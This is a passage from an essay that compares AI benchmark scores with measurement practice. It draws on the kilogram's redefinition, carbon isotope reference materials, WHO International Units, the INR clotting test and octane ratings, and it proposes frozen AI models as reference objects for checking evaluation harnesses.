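Scaffolds have larger effects. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real problems in open-source Python projects by editing the code. According to Epoch, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports a wider gap for DeepSeek R1-0528, which scored 33% with Epoch's tools and 57.6% in DeepSeek's own report, which used a scaffold called Agentless.

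More recent results are mixed. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two 2026 models with three scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, or four tasks, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A definition that omits the token budget could therefore hide most of the difference between two scaffolds.

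A scaffold's effect on a score can depend on the model. In results that Batzner and colleagues collected, switching from one scaffold to another substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another. Evaluators therefore can't subtract a fixed number of points for each scaffold, the way the cook subtracted 3 g. They would have to work out a correction for each combination of model and scaffold.

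Epoch AI has responded by specifying its own version of the test in detail. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page lists the version number, the tools, the token limits and the 484 problems that run reliably on its computers. When Epoch upgraded the scaffold, environment and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly, and its main chart now shows only results from the new version. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped using the benchmark that same month because models had increasingly seen its contents in training. The scaffold comparisons are still informative, since each compares a model with itself on the same problems, but the scaffold's effect on scores may differ on unfamiliar code.

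Scores also depend on the provider, particularly for open models, which many companies run. Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on several open models through different providers, with everything else the same, and found that every model's score varied. Some providers cut answers off below their advertised token limits, and others returned empty replies or refused requests because of heavy traffic. On one route to Amazon's service, gpt-oss's reasoning-effort setting never reached the model, so its scores were the same at all three levels.

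In this experiment, Epoch counted requests that still failed after retries as wrong answers, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. Either rule can be right, because a customer who depends on the service will want failures to count, while a researcher studying the model will not.

### A procedure or something broader

Several methods can measure the mass of flour, and they should agree. Other quantities are defined by the procedure used to measure them. CCQM (2019), the BIPM's committee for chemical and biological measurement, discusses examples such as enzyme activity and crude fibre in food. Results for such a quantity are comparable only if they come from the same documented and widely accepted procedure.

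To estimate protein in food, for example, laboratories measure nitrogen by the Kjeldahl method and multiply the result by a conversion factor that depends on the food. CCQM recommends defining the measurand as the amount of nitrogen rather than of protein. Nitrogen is less interesting to someone who wants to know about protein, but laboratories can agree on the amount.

What SWE-bench Verified measures can likewise be defined narrowly, as the share of problems for which the model's code passes the benchmark's automatic tests, or more broadly, as the share that the model fixes well enough for the project to accept. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects to review such fixes, and they would have rejected many that passed the tests. Four reviewers are a small sample, and their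 projects account for only 95 of the 500 problems, but the result is enough to show that the two quantities differ.

NIST tells its staff to name the method whenever a method defines the measurand, and to mark the quantity's name with a word such as "conventional". An evaluator could follow this by reporting a "conventional SWE-bench Verified pass rate". A broader name, such as "coding ability", needs a definition that doesn't depend on the test, and evidence that different tests of it agree. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which either had a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure or didn't define it. Scores on those benchmarks can support claims only about the narrower quantity defined by the test.

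### One measurand written out

The table compares the usual one-line definition, "gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond", with a full one. In the full definition, the questions, prompt and answer format follow Epoch's public code, and the other choices are illustrative.

| Part of the definition | One-line version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Accuracy | Expected share of right answers, with every question weighted equally |
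| Questions | GPQA-Diamond | The 198 questions in a stated revision of the public dataset, and no wider population |
| Model | gpt-oss-120b | The weights that OpenAI released, identified by a checksum, at high reasoning effort |
| Provider | Not stated | The laboratory's own server, with a stated version of the software that runs the model |
| Prompt | Not stated | Epoch's template, word for word, with no added system message and the options in a new random order for each run |
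| Sampling | Not stated | Temperature 1.0, with no other limits on the random draw |
| Tools | Not stated | None |
| Token limit | Not stated | 100,000 per answer, including reasoning |
| Attempts | Not stated | One per question in each run; the laboratory averages 16 runs to estimate the quantity |
| Scoring | Not stated | Right if the final letter matches the answer key; wrong if the letter is missing, in the wrong format or cut off by the token limit |
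| Failed requests | Not stated | Repeated until the model replies, and never counted as wrong |

The token limit is high because gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to run this test properly, as Epoch found when some providers allowed fewer. The full version still leaves out the hardware. According to Epoch, even how an operator divides a model among processors has a small but measurable effect on scores. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the hardware for this kind of reason. A laboratory could run the test on two machines and add a row for hardware if the scores differed by more than its readers would tolerate.

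## Reference objects in physical measurement

Even when a measurand is fully defined, a laboratory still needs a reference to check its instrument against. Until 2019, the ultimate reference for mass was a metal cylinder kept near Paris. The Planck constant has since replaced it, but metrologists still have to compare kilograms with one another. Chemists who measure carbon isotopes have had worse trouble with their reference materials.

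### The prototype and its copies

The International Prototype of the Kilogram is a cylinder about 39 mm high and 39 mm across, made of 90% platinum and 10% iridium, an alloy that resists corrosion. An international conference approved it in 1889. According to BIPM's *International Prototype of the Kilogram (IPK)*, it had two official copies at first and now has six. The committee that oversees BIPM strictly supervises access to all seven cylinders. BIPM has also made more than 110 platinum-iridium prototypes for itself and 45 member countries.

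Every weighing risks wearing the metal, so BIPM kept the international prototype kilogram in its safe and calibrated other countries' kilograms with working standards. It rarely compared the prototype with the copies and the national prototypes. NIST's *Kilogram* dates these comparisons to 1899–1911, 1939–1953 and 1988–1992.

Dirt from the air sticks to the metal even in a safe, so technicians cleaned the cylinders with solvent and steam before comparing them. In 2014, cleaning removed about 17 micrograms (µg, millionths of a gram) from the prototype. The definition of the kilogram therefore had to refer to the prototype just after cleaning.

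### Which one changed?

Over 100 years, most of the official copies gained mass relative to the prototype, by about 50 µg on average, or five parts in 100 million. But a balance only shows the difference in mass between two objects. It would give the same reading if a copy had gained 50 µg, if the prototype had lost 50 µg, or if both had gained mass and the copy had gained 50 µg more.

The definition could not be used to tell whether the prototype had changed, because the prototype was exactly one kilogram whatever happened to it. If somebody had filed a milligram off it, the mass of every other object, expressed in kilograms, would have increased.

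The copies drifted from the prototype by somewhat different amounts, so at least some of them must have changed. But they were made of the same alloy as the prototype and treated similarly, so a change common to all of them would never have shown up. NIST thinks the copies most likely gained mass and the prototype lost some.

In 2014, BIPM took the prototype out again to prepare for the new definition. If the old trend had continued, the copies would have gained roughly another 10 µg since 1991, but their average change was only 1 µg.

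The working standards, however, had lost mass. BIPM had estimated in 2013 that they represented the prototype with a standard uncertainty of 7 µg, but masses based on them turned out to be 35 µg too high. BIPM had monitored the working standards mainly by comparing them with one another, which is a poor way to detect a loss that most of them share.

### The 2019 definition

Since 20 May 2019, the kilogram has been defined by fixing the Planck constant, which relates a photon's energy to its frequency, at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The joule is defined in terms of the kilogram, the metre and the second, so with the metre and second already defined, the constant's value determines the kilogram.

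The kilogram is defined by the Planck constant, which can't be placed on a balance the way a metal cylinder can. The *Guide to the Consensus Value of the kilogram* (2025), from BIPM's committee for mass (CCM), explains the two methods that laboratories use to determine an object's mass from the constant.

The Kibble balance works in two steps. First, a current $I$ runs through a coil in a magnetic field, and the operator adjusts it until the electromagnetic force holds up the weight, so that $mg = BLI$. Here $m$ is the mass, $g$ the local acceleration due to gravity, $B$ the strength of the field and $L$ the length of wire in the coil. It is hard to measure $B$ and $L$ well enough. In the second step, the coil therefore moves through the same field at speed $v$, which produces a voltage $U = BLv$. Combining the two equations eliminates $BL$:

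$$m = \frac{UI}{gv}$$

In an invented example, if the coil produces 1 volt when it moves at 2 mm per second, and a current of 19.62 milliamperes holds up the weight where $g$ is 9.81 m/s², the mass is 1 kg. Laboratories measure the voltage and current using quantum effects that depend on the Planck constant and the electron's charge. The charge cancels when the voltage and current are multiplied, leaving the Planck constant, some frequencies and whole numbers.

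The other method counts atoms. A laboratory takes a nearly perfect sphere, about 94 mm across, cut from a single crystal of almost pure silicon-28. The crystal repeats a tiny cube that contains eight atoms. If the sphere has volume $V$ and the cube has side $a$, the number of atoms is

$$N = \frac{8V}{a^3}$$

or about $2.15 \times 10^{25}$ for a kilogram. Physicists can calculate the mass of one silicon atom very accurately from the Planck constant, and multiplying it by $N$ gives the mass of the crystal. They then correct for defects in the crystal and add the mass of the thin layer, mostly oxide, on its surface.

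### The consensus value

In principle, any institute with one of these experiments can now produce its own kilogram, but the experiments didn't agree well enough for this to work in practice. The eight measurements of the Planck constant available in 2017 differed by as much as four standard uncertainties (Stock and Davidson, 2026, *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram*). If each institute had used its own experiment after the redefinition, kilograms from different countries would have differed. CCM therefore asked the institutes to base their calibrations on a shared "consensus value".

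The consensus value comes from a series of comparisons. Each institute uses its experiment to determine the mass of one or two 1 kg weights and sends them to BIPM, which weighs them all against the same reference. *Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the third comparison, with ten institutes. Six used Kibble balances, China's NIM used a related device called a joule balance, and three used silicon spheres. Most of the weighings at BIPM had a standard uncertainty of 1.5 µg, compared with 12 to 54 µg for the institutes' own results, so nearly all the disagreement came from the experiments.

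After each comparison, BIPM calculates a weighted average of the results. The latest three averages put a kilogram weight 18.8, 15.2 and 10.7 µg below the value based on the old prototype. Their mean is 14.9 µg, but the official figure is 12 µg because the previous figure was 7 µg and CCM's rules let it limit any change to 5 µg. The limit is meant to keep the world's mass scale from jumping when an experiment improves or a different group of institutes takes part. CCM's *Calculation of the Consensus Value for the Kilogram 2026* (2026) gives the current best value for the mass of the old prototype as 1 kg − 12 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 20 µg.

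| In force from | Mass of the old prototype | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2019 | 1 kg | 10 µg |
| 1 February 2021 | 1 kg − 2 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2023 | 1 kg − 7 µg | 20 µg |
| 1 March 2026 | 1 kg − 12 µg | 20 µg |

The 20 µg uncertainty was also set by agreement. The statistical uncertainty of the mean is only 4.7 µg, but CCM chose a figure typical of a mature experiment and large enough to bring the most accurate experiments into agreement. Calibrations therefore have larger stated uncertainties than they did under the old definition. BIPM can typically calibrate a national kilogram to 5 µg relative to the prototype, but only to 21 µg relative to the consensus value. Under the new definition, however, the unit itself can no longer drift. Most users will never notice either effect.

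Agreement is improving. The Canadian and German results differed by 50 µg in the 2021 comparison and by 28 µg in the latest one, with a combined standard uncertainty of 18 µg. They moved closer partly because PTB in Germany found that its software had underestimated the oxygen on its silicon spheres. Correcting this and a smaller related error made the spheres about 15 µg heavier. PTB's two earlier results probably had a similar error, which their stated uncertainties of 13 and 14 µg did not comfortably cover.

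All ten results in the third comparison passed a statistical test of consistency, but half the institutes had uncertainties above 35 µg, which made the test easier to pass. The consensus value will stay in use until CCM decides that the experiments agree well enough. Among other things, CCM requires at least five experiments to give consistent results in two successive comparisons.

### Carbon standards that ran out or drifted

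About 1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, and nearly all the rest is carbon-12. The exact ratio helps scientists to trace the sources of carbon dioxide in the air, detect fake foods and reconstruct past climates. They report it as a relative difference from a standard, in parts per thousand (‰):

$$\delta^{13}\mathrm{C} = \frac{R_{\text{sample}}}{R_{\text{standard}}} - 1$$

where $R$ is the ratio of carbon-13 to carbon-12. The first standard, in the 1950s, was PDB, calcium carbonate from a fossil in South Carolina. Laboratories used it all up. In the mid-1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which looks after these scales, introduced a limestone called NBS 19 with an assigned value of exactly +1.95‰. The new scale was called VPDB, and its zero point belongs to a virtual material that has never existed.

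One fixed point wasn't enough, because the instruments tend to compress the scale. In 2006, chemists added a second one at the other end, a lithium carbonate called LSVEC with a value of exactly −46.6‰, and agreement between laboratories improved. In 2015, however, the IAEA noticed that LSVEC from different storage containers gave different values. *SI-traceable carbon isotope ratios* (Dunn, Malinovskiy and Goenaga-Infante, 2019) explains that water in the material had absorbed carbon dioxide from the air, and the carbon dioxide then exchanged carbon with the carbonate. In 2017, the international commission on atomic weights advised laboratories to stop using LSVEC for carbon (CIAAW, *Carbon Isotope Materials*).

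Suppose one container of LSVEC has drifted to −46.3‰ and a laboratory still calibrates with a value of −46.6‰. This error will stretch the laboratory's scale by about 0.6%, so a sample at −40‰ will come out at about −40.26‰, while a sample near zero will hardly change. A shift of 0.26‰ is large in a field whose best reference materials have standard uncertainties of about 0.01‰.

By then, chemists had used LSVEC to assign values to most new reference materials, so discarding it would not have removed it from the traceability chain. At a meeting in 2024, experts considered keeping the LSVEC scale with a substitute material, returning to NBS 19 alone, or recognising both scales. They chose to recognise both (Camin, Besic and colleagues, 2025, *Stable Isotope Reference Materials and Scale Definitions*). The scales differ by 0.14 to 0.30‰ for samples around −45‰. Converting between them is possible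 but adds uncertainty.

The δ13C value of one replacement material, USGS44, depends on the scale used. *USGS44, a new high-purity calcium carbonate reference material for δ13C measurements* (Qi, Moossen and colleagues) reports a measured value of −42.21‰ on the LSVEC scale. *How Well Do We Know VPDB* (Moossen, Steur and colleagues, 2025) compares measurements from three laboratories and gives −42.07‰ on the scale based on NBS 19 alone. Both values are right, so a report that omits the name of the scale is ambiguous by 0.14‰.

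### Keeping a reference usable

Anyone choosing a reference object should keep more than one. In the latest kilogram comparison, NIM sent a platinum-iridium weight and a steel one. Their results differed by 195 µg, and neither NIM nor BIPM could explain why, since NIM's own checks before and after the trip had shown a change of only 15 µg. If NIM had sent only the steel weight, its joule balance would have looked badly wrong. Because it had sent both, it could withdraw the steel one and stay in the comparison.

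Copies of the same kind can fail together, as BIPM's working standards did, so it helps to make some references differently. *Challenges in maintaining the artefact-based carbon stable isotope scale* (Assonov, Gröning and Fajgelj, 2019) proposed several fixed points for the carbon scale, based on both carbonates and carbon dioxide, partly because comparing them would make drift easier to detect.

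A reference object should be used sparingly, but it has to be used to be of any value. After the surprise of 2014, BIPM divided its 12 working standards into three groups. It uses six for everyday calibrations, three once a year to check those six, and three once every five years, after cleaning, to check the yearly set. If everyday handling wears down the first six, comparison with the less-used weights should reveal it.

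These weights still link one kilogram comparison to the next, years after the redefinition. Stock and colleagues write that, for comparing experiments, BIPM's mass unit "has to be stable, but not accurate". An error shared by every participant cancels out. This is also the basic appeal of using a frozen AI model as a reference.

A successor should be ready while the old reference still works. IAEA began work on replacing NBS 19 in 2011. It crushed about 15 kg of Carrara marble, sealed the first batch in 5,000 glass ampoules under argon and stored the other batches for later. It then measured the marble, now called IAEA-603, against the remaining NBS 19 and kept some NBS 19 back to check for drift. LSVEC had no successor in place when it failed. Qi and colleagues had to use fresh portions of LSVEC to place USGS44 on the LSVEC scale, because no independent material existed for that end of the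 scale.

Users need records of which reference value or scale a measurement used, as well as the reference objects themselves. CCM recommends that calibration certificates name the 2026 consensus value, so that users can correct for the 5 µg step when they compare a weight's old and new masses. Under the rules the isotope experts agreed in 2024, changing a fixed point creates a new scale, which must have a new name.

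A definition without a reference object would not avoid all this work. Dunn and colleagues have measured absolute carbon isotope ratios by weighing out mixtures of nearly pure carbon-12 and carbon-13 compounds, so in principle the scale need not depend on any particular reference material. But the recommended absolute ratio for VPDB has an uncertainty of about 2‰ at 95% confidence, roughly a hundred times that of IAEA-603's value on the artefact-based scale, so most laboratories have good reason to keep using the reference material. And when several laboratories can realise a unit independently, as with the kilogram, their results can disagree, and they can detect this only by comparing them.

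## Agreed units where no link to the SI exists

Chemists could in principle replace their carbon reference materials by counting atoms, but much of medicine has no such alternative. A doctor who injects an antitoxin needs to know how much toxin it will neutralise. Weighing the vial doesn't help, because two batches with the same mass of protein can differ greatly in strength. To make measurements comparable, people in medicine agree to use a particular batch of material as the reference, while those in industry often agree on a procedure.

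### The International Unit

*International Biological Reference Preparations for Epidemic Infectious Diseases* (Rampling, Page and Horby, 2019) traces the idea of agreed units to the first diphtheria antitoxins, around 1900. Producers made them in horses, and the French product worked while the English one did not. Paul Ehrlich proposed keeping a standard antitoxin, measured in units, so that producers could check each new batch against it. The League of Nations began supplying such standards in the 1920s, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has provided them since 1947.

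To make a new standard, a specialised centre takes a bulk quantity of material and typically freeze-dries it in thousands of sealed glass ampoules. Laboratories in several countries then test the ampoules using a range of methods. As WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* describes, an expert committee considers the results and, where appropriate, assigns the material a value in International Units (IU). The process usually takes two to three years. NIBSC, a British institute, develops and distributes more than 90% of WHO's standards.

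When a substance has never had a standard, the committee can assign any number to the first one. The first standard for adalimumab, an antibody drug for arthritis, has a value of 500 IU for each of four activities, according to *The First WHO International Standard for Adalimumab*. The only connection between a unit of binding and a unit of cell-killing is that the same ampoule contains 500 of each.

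The choice does no harm because laboratories only use the standard for comparison. They test dilutions of the standard and of a sample side by side. If the sample has the same effect as the standard when it is four times as dilute, it contains four times as many units per millilitre. Living cells and reagents vary from day to day, but the variation affects the standard and the sample alike, so it largely cancels.

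Ampoules of the WHO standard are scarce, so most laboratories use a working standard calibrated against it. For a test of antibodies to Lassa virus, scientists pooled plasma from people who had recovered from the disease and compared it with the WHO standard in six runs. *Development and validation of a pseudotyped virus neutralization assay* reports a value of 31.8 IU/mL for the pool, with a 95% interval from 27.6 to 36.6. An uncertainty of about 14% would be much too large for a brass weight, but it is far better than having no common scale.

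An agreed unit works only among those who have adopted it. Until 2009, the United States measured the blood thinner heparin in its own unit, about 10% larger than the WHO's. The VA Center for Medication Safety told American hospitals in *Heparin and Change in USP Monograph* (2009) that the two units would match from 1 October, so a vial with the same number on its label would be roughly 10% weaker. For a time pharmacies stocked both old and new heparin, and the US drug regulator, the FDA, suggested that they keep the two apart and use up the old supply first.

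Ampoules also run out, so the centre calibrates each new batch against the old one to keep the unit the same size. Each replacement adds some error. Suppose each has a standard uncertainty of 2%. After five replacements, independent errors would combine to give a standard uncertainty of $\sqrt{5} \times 2\%$, or about 4.5%. If every replacement were 2% off in the same direction, the unit would have moved by about 10%.

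### The clotting test

People who take warfarin or a similar drug need regular blood tests, because too much of it causes bleeding and too little allows clots. A laboratory adds a reagent called thromboplastin to the patient's plasma and times how long it takes to clot. The result depends heavily on the reagent. For the same patient, one reagent might multiply the normal clotting time by 2.5 and another by only 1.66. Laboratories therefore convert the ratio to an international normalized ratio (INR):

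$$\mathrm{INR} = \left(\frac{T_{\text{patient}}}{T_{\text{normal}}}\right)^{\mathrm{ISI}}$$

The exponent, the international sensitivity index (ISI), describes the reagent. If the first reagent has an ISI of 1.0, the INR is 2.5. If the second has an ISI of 1.8, the INR is $1.66^{1.8}$, which is also about 2.5. Doctors aim for an INR between 2 and 3 for most patients. A doctor who saw only the raw ratios might raise the dose for a patient who was already getting enough.

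To find a new reagent's ISI, a laboratory tests the same plasma samples with the new reagent and with a reference reagent. Both should give each patient the same INR. Setting the two INRs equal and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln T_{\text{ref}} = \text{constant} + \frac{\mathrm{ISI}_{\text{new}}}{\mathrm{ISI}_{\text{ref}}}\,\ln T_{\text{new}}$$

so the points should lie on a straight line, and its slope times the reference reagent's ISI is the new reagent's ISI.

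WHO's newest reference reagent got its value this way. *International collaborative study for the calibration of a proposed World Health Organization International Standard* (van der Helm, van Rijn and colleagues, 2026) describes how eight operators in four European laboratories compared the new reagent with its predecessor, which had an ISI of 1.11. Each operator tested fresh plasma from 20 healthy people and 60 patients over ten days. The first operator's slope was 0.9952, which gives an ISI of 1.10. The eight operators' ISI values ranged from 1.04 to 1.12, with a mean of 1.08 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.11). For a patient with an INR of 3.0, that interval alone corresponds to a range of 2.91 to 3.09.

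The operators timed the clots by hand, tilting a glass tube and watching. They did this because the ISI depends on how the clot is timed, and the 23,000 ampoules should last at least 20 years, longer than most commercial instruments stay in use. Training the operators also reduced the spread of their ISI values, which had a relative standard deviation of 2.8%, compared with 3.5 to 6.5% in an earlier study without training.

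Earlier replacements went less well. WHO used to keep two reference reagents, one human and one from rabbits, and gave each successor the average of the ISIs found with both. The two disagreed slightly, and the gap widened with every replacement. Nobody has found the cause, though van der Helm and colleagues think it unlikely that the reagents had deteriorated. After the previous replacement of the human reagent, INRs from one commercial product shifted by 4.3%, or about 0.1 at an INR of 2.5. The international working group that organised the study proposes to let the rabbit reagent run out and trace every INR to the human one. This would stop the two from diverging but also remove a check that had exposed the problem.

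### Reference materials that mislead

The same study included four freeze-dried plasmas of the kind sold for checking clotting tests. If the operators had calibrated the new reagent with these instead of fresh plasma, they would have found an ISI of 1.24, about 15% too high. A patient with a true INR of 3.0 would have got a result of about 3.5, and the doctor might have cut a correct dose. Yet the operators' INRs for the freeze-dried plasmas agreed to within 3 or 4%, which shows that laboratories can agree closely on a reference material that behaves differently from patients' blood.

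Metrologists say that such a material lacks commutability. Wise, Cavalier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials (SRMs) for determining serum total 25-hydroxyvitamin D* that a given amount of the substance in a commutable material produces the same response as it would in a patient's sample, whichever of two or more methods one uses.

WHO's standard for JC virus fails this test for some methods. The virus can cause a fatal brain disease in people with weak immune systems. Laboratories estimate how much of it a patient has by copying and counting one short stretch of its DNA, and different tests target different stretches. To make enough virus for a standard, producers grew it in cell cultures. *Copy Number Heterogeneity of JC Virus Standards* (Greninger, Bateman et al., 2017) reports sequencing that showed much of this virus had lost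 a large part of one gene, called T antigen. Other regions of the genome were up to eight times as common as that part. In a patient's urine sample, the T antigen region was as common as the rest.

Suppose two laboratories calibrate their tests with the WHO standard, but one targets an intact region and the other targets the missing part. The second laboratory's test detects only an eighth of the DNA stated on the standard's label, so the laboratory multiplies all its results by eight. If the first laboratory reports 1,000 units for a patient, the second reports 8,000, and both results are traceable to the same standard.

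In *Deep Sequencing and Molecular Characterisation of BK Virus and JC Virus*, Govind, Fritzsche and colleagues (2023) confirmed the deletions, although they found a factor of about five, and detected no complete copy of the genome. They still defend the standard because it brought laboratories into closer agreement in the trials before its adoption. For the related BK virus, a similarly damaged standard worked far better than an artificial one with a perfect sequence. Several of these scientists work at the institute that makes the standards, but their evidence is compatible with Greninger's. The standard helps laboratories whose tests target intact regions, and Govind and colleagues advise against calibrating on the T antigen gene.

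Users can follow a standard's instructions and still calibrate a test wrongly. The instructions for WHO's cytomegalovirus standard told users to dilute it in whatever they normally test, such as plasma or whole blood. Jones, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Commutability of Cytomegalovirus WHO International Standard in Different Matrices*, found that patients' samples gave the same result in both, but the standard gave a result 2.5 times too low in whole blood. Calibrating in whole blood would have made every patient's result 2.5 times too high, so the company calibrated its test in plasma.

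To check a reference material, laboratories measure a few dozen patient samples by two methods, plot one set of results against the other and see whether the material falls within the scatter. This test is too lenient when the methods are noisy, because almost any material falls within a wide scatter. Under newer guidelines, laboratories compare the material's deviation with the largest medically acceptable error.

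A finding that a reference material is commutable holds only for the methods compared, as Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez (2025) stress in *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration, trueness verification*. For example, *Commutability of Possible External Quality Assessment Materials for Cardiac Troponin Measurement* reports that a NIST material for troponin, a heart-attack marker, was commutable for two of six pairs of tests, with errors from −65% to 124% for the others. Pooled human serum was commutable for all six. Evaluators who use old AI models as references for new ones will also need to ask whether the old models behave like the new ones under the evaluation methods being compared.

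### Six ways to be traceable

ISO 17511 is the international standard on traceability for medical laboratory tests. *The six Traceability Models of ISO 17511:2020* (Theodorsson, 2022) describes the standard's six calibration hierarchies, which differ in what is at the top of the chain. Most examples in this table are common ones from laboratory medicine.

| Hierarchy | Top of the chain | Link to the SI | Example |
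|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A pure reference substance and a reference procedure | Yes | Blood glucose |
| 2 | A reference procedure that defines the quantity | Yes | Enzyme activity |
| 3 | A reference procedure calibrated with one particular substance | Yes | Haemoglobin A1c, a marker of long-term blood sugar |
| 4 | An agreed international material and a protocol for giving it a value | No | Many substances measured in IU |
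| 5 | An agreed protocol for making different tests match | No | Thyroid-stimulating hormone |
| 6 | A manufacturer's own material or procedure | No | A new marker that only one company tests for |

The INR comes closest to the fourth hierarchy, although its timing technique matters as much as the reagent. The fifth hierarchy was new in the 2020 edition, according to JCTLM (2021), a committee on traceability in laboratory medicine. Under it, manufacturers measure a shared set of samples, and each works out a formula that brings its results into line with the others'. The companion standard for such protocols also covers cases where a reference material exists but isn't commutable, according to the listing by ASN, Senegal's standards body.

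At the sixth level, a company can keep its results consistent from one batch to the next, often by using samples from the first batch to assign values to the second. Its results are traceable in the formal sense, but nobody can compare them with a competitor's.

A link to the SI doesn't guarantee comparability either. Laboratories can report enzyme activity in SI units, as the amount of a chemical that the enzyme converts per second, but the rate depends on temperature, acidity and the other chemicals present. The second hierarchy therefore has a procedure at the top to fix these conditions.

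### Hardness and octane

Engineers measure the hardness of steel in much the same spirit. In the Rockwell C test, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, raises the force to about 1,471 newtons, returns to the small force and records how much deeper the cone now sits. If the extra depth is $h$, the hardness is

$$\mathrm{HRC} = 100 - \frac{h}{0.002\ \text{mm}}$$

so a depth of 0.08 mm gives 60, about right for a hard knife blade. The force and the depth are both traceable to the SI. But no SI unit of hardness lies behind the scale, and the number would change if the machine used a steel ball or held the force for longer. Engineers do have tables for converting between hardness scales, but these are empirical and hold only for particular kinds of metal. Workshops check their machines with steel blocks that a reference laboratory has already tested.

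The octane number of petrol combines a fixed procedure with reference materials. It describes how well a fuel resists knocking, which happens when part of the fuel in a cylinder explodes instead of burning smoothly. The scale assigns 100 to iso-octane, which resists knocking well, and 0 to heptane, which knocks easily. A blend of 95% iso-octane and 5% heptane by volume therefore has an octane number of 95.

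A laboratory runs the fuel in a standard single-cylinder engine with an adjustable compression ratio and records how strongly it knocks. It then runs two reference blends in the same engine, one slightly better than the fuel and one slightly worse. Suppose the knock meter shows 58 for a blend of 94, 46 for a blend of 96 and 49 for the fuel. The octane number is

$$94 + \frac{58 - 49}{58 - 46} \times 2 = 95.5$$

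Engine wear or a change in the weather affects all three readings in nearly the same way, so most of the effect cancels.

The test has two versions, the research method and the motor method. The motor method runs the engine faster and with a hotter mixture. Typical European petrol scores about 95 on the research method and 85 on the motor method, but the difference varies from fuel to fuel, so the two methods can rank a pair of fuels in opposite orders. The methods measure resistance to knocking under different conditions, so neither is wrong, and a real car engine will match neither set of conditions exactly.

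### What an AI score resembles

An AI capability score most resembles an octane number. Both describe performance in a standard apparatus under chosen conditions, and people use both to predict performance elsewhere, such as in a car on the road or in a company's own software. The two octane tests, the research and motor methods, are like two scaffolds that suit different models.

The International Unit is a worse match for AI evaluation scores because it measures an amount. Half an ampoule contains half the units, and laboratories rely on this whenever they compare dilutions. Language models have no equivalent of dilution, and a model that scores 80% doesn't have twice the ability of one that scores 40%.

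The INR uses an exponent to reconcile clotting reagents that give very different raw numbers. An exponent can stretch or shrink a scale but can't change the order of the results, so the INR works because different reagents put patients in nearly the same order. When van der Helm and colleagues compared the old and new reference reagents, the two INRs for the same patient typically differed by only 3 to 6%. If two AI tests rank models differently, no such conversion can make them agree. Some pairs of AI tests may behave as well as two clotting reagents, but researchers have to show this for each pair, on many models.

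The strongest rival to octane as an analogy is Rockwell hardness, which depends entirely on a procedure, as a benchmark score does. It describes most published AI scores better than octane does, because evaluators rarely run reference models alongside the model under test. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores differ by 15 points, as one would expect of readings from two hardness machines with different cones and no test blocks. In ISO's terms, most benchmarks are at the sixth level, where the test's builder also supplies the only reference, its answer key. But providers change their models and software without notice, whereas steel stays the same between tests. Evaluators therefore have more need than metallurgists of the kind of references octane testing uses, which go through the same apparatus at the same time as the sample.

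The comparison with octane has limits. Iso-octane and heptane are simple chemicals that any supplier can reproduce, and a laboratory can blend them to any value from 0 to 100. Evaluators can't blend two AI models to get one of intermediate ability, so they would need reference models at many levels and would have to keep adding stronger ones. Fuel chemists had a mild version of this problem when aviation fuels outperformed pure iso-octane, and they extended the scale by adding measured doses of a lead compound to the iso-octane. A language model may also have been trained on the test questions, a problem with no equivalent in fuel testing.

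## Using a frozen AI model as a reference object

An AI evaluator could keep a language model unchanged and test it alongside each new model, much as an octane laboratory tests reference fuels alongside its samples. If the unchanged model's score changes by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the harness, the prompt, the grader or the computers that run the model. A laboratory can check its balance in the same way by weighing the same brass weight every morning.

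A frozen AI model has one advantage over a brass or platinum reference object. It is a file, so anyone who has it can make a perfect copy and verify it. But the file does nothing until a computer runs it, and companies keep many of the best models private.

### Making a reference model

A laboratory would start with a model whose developer has published the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. It would compute a checksum, a short string of characters that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does. It would also save the software that runs the model, record the hardware, and give copies to several other institutions. If a copy were damaged, it would fail its checksum, and its owner could replace it with a good one. Platinum kilograms are harder to check, because weighing two of them against each other can't show which one has changed.

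Next, the model needs an assigned value. Suppose the laboratory runs it 16 times on a fully defined test of 500 chemistry questions and gets an average score of 71.0%. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so the average has a standard uncertainty of about 0.4 points. The laboratory then repeats the work on other kinds of hardware, finds slightly more variation than chance explains, and raises the uncertainty to 0.6 points. The certificate would list the 71.0% value and its uncertainty, along with the checksum, software, sampling settings and exact test version.

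A frozen model's reference value applies only to a particular test. Unlike a 500 g weight, which has the same mass on every balance, a model scores differently on each test, so the laboratory has to determine a separate reference value for each one.

The certificate also needs an expiry date. The model file does not wear out, but hardware that can run the saved software gradually disappears, and new models may become so much stronger that comparing them with the reference reveals little. Before the certificate expires, the laboratory should test a successor alongside the old model, as the IAEA did when it replaced its carbon standard NBS 19.

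### Checking a new harness

Suppose a second laboratory writes its own harness for the chemistry test, runs the reference model 16 times and gets 68.2%. That is 2.8 points below the certified value, about four times the combined standard uncertainty of 0.7 points, so the new harness almost certainly gives scores that are too low.

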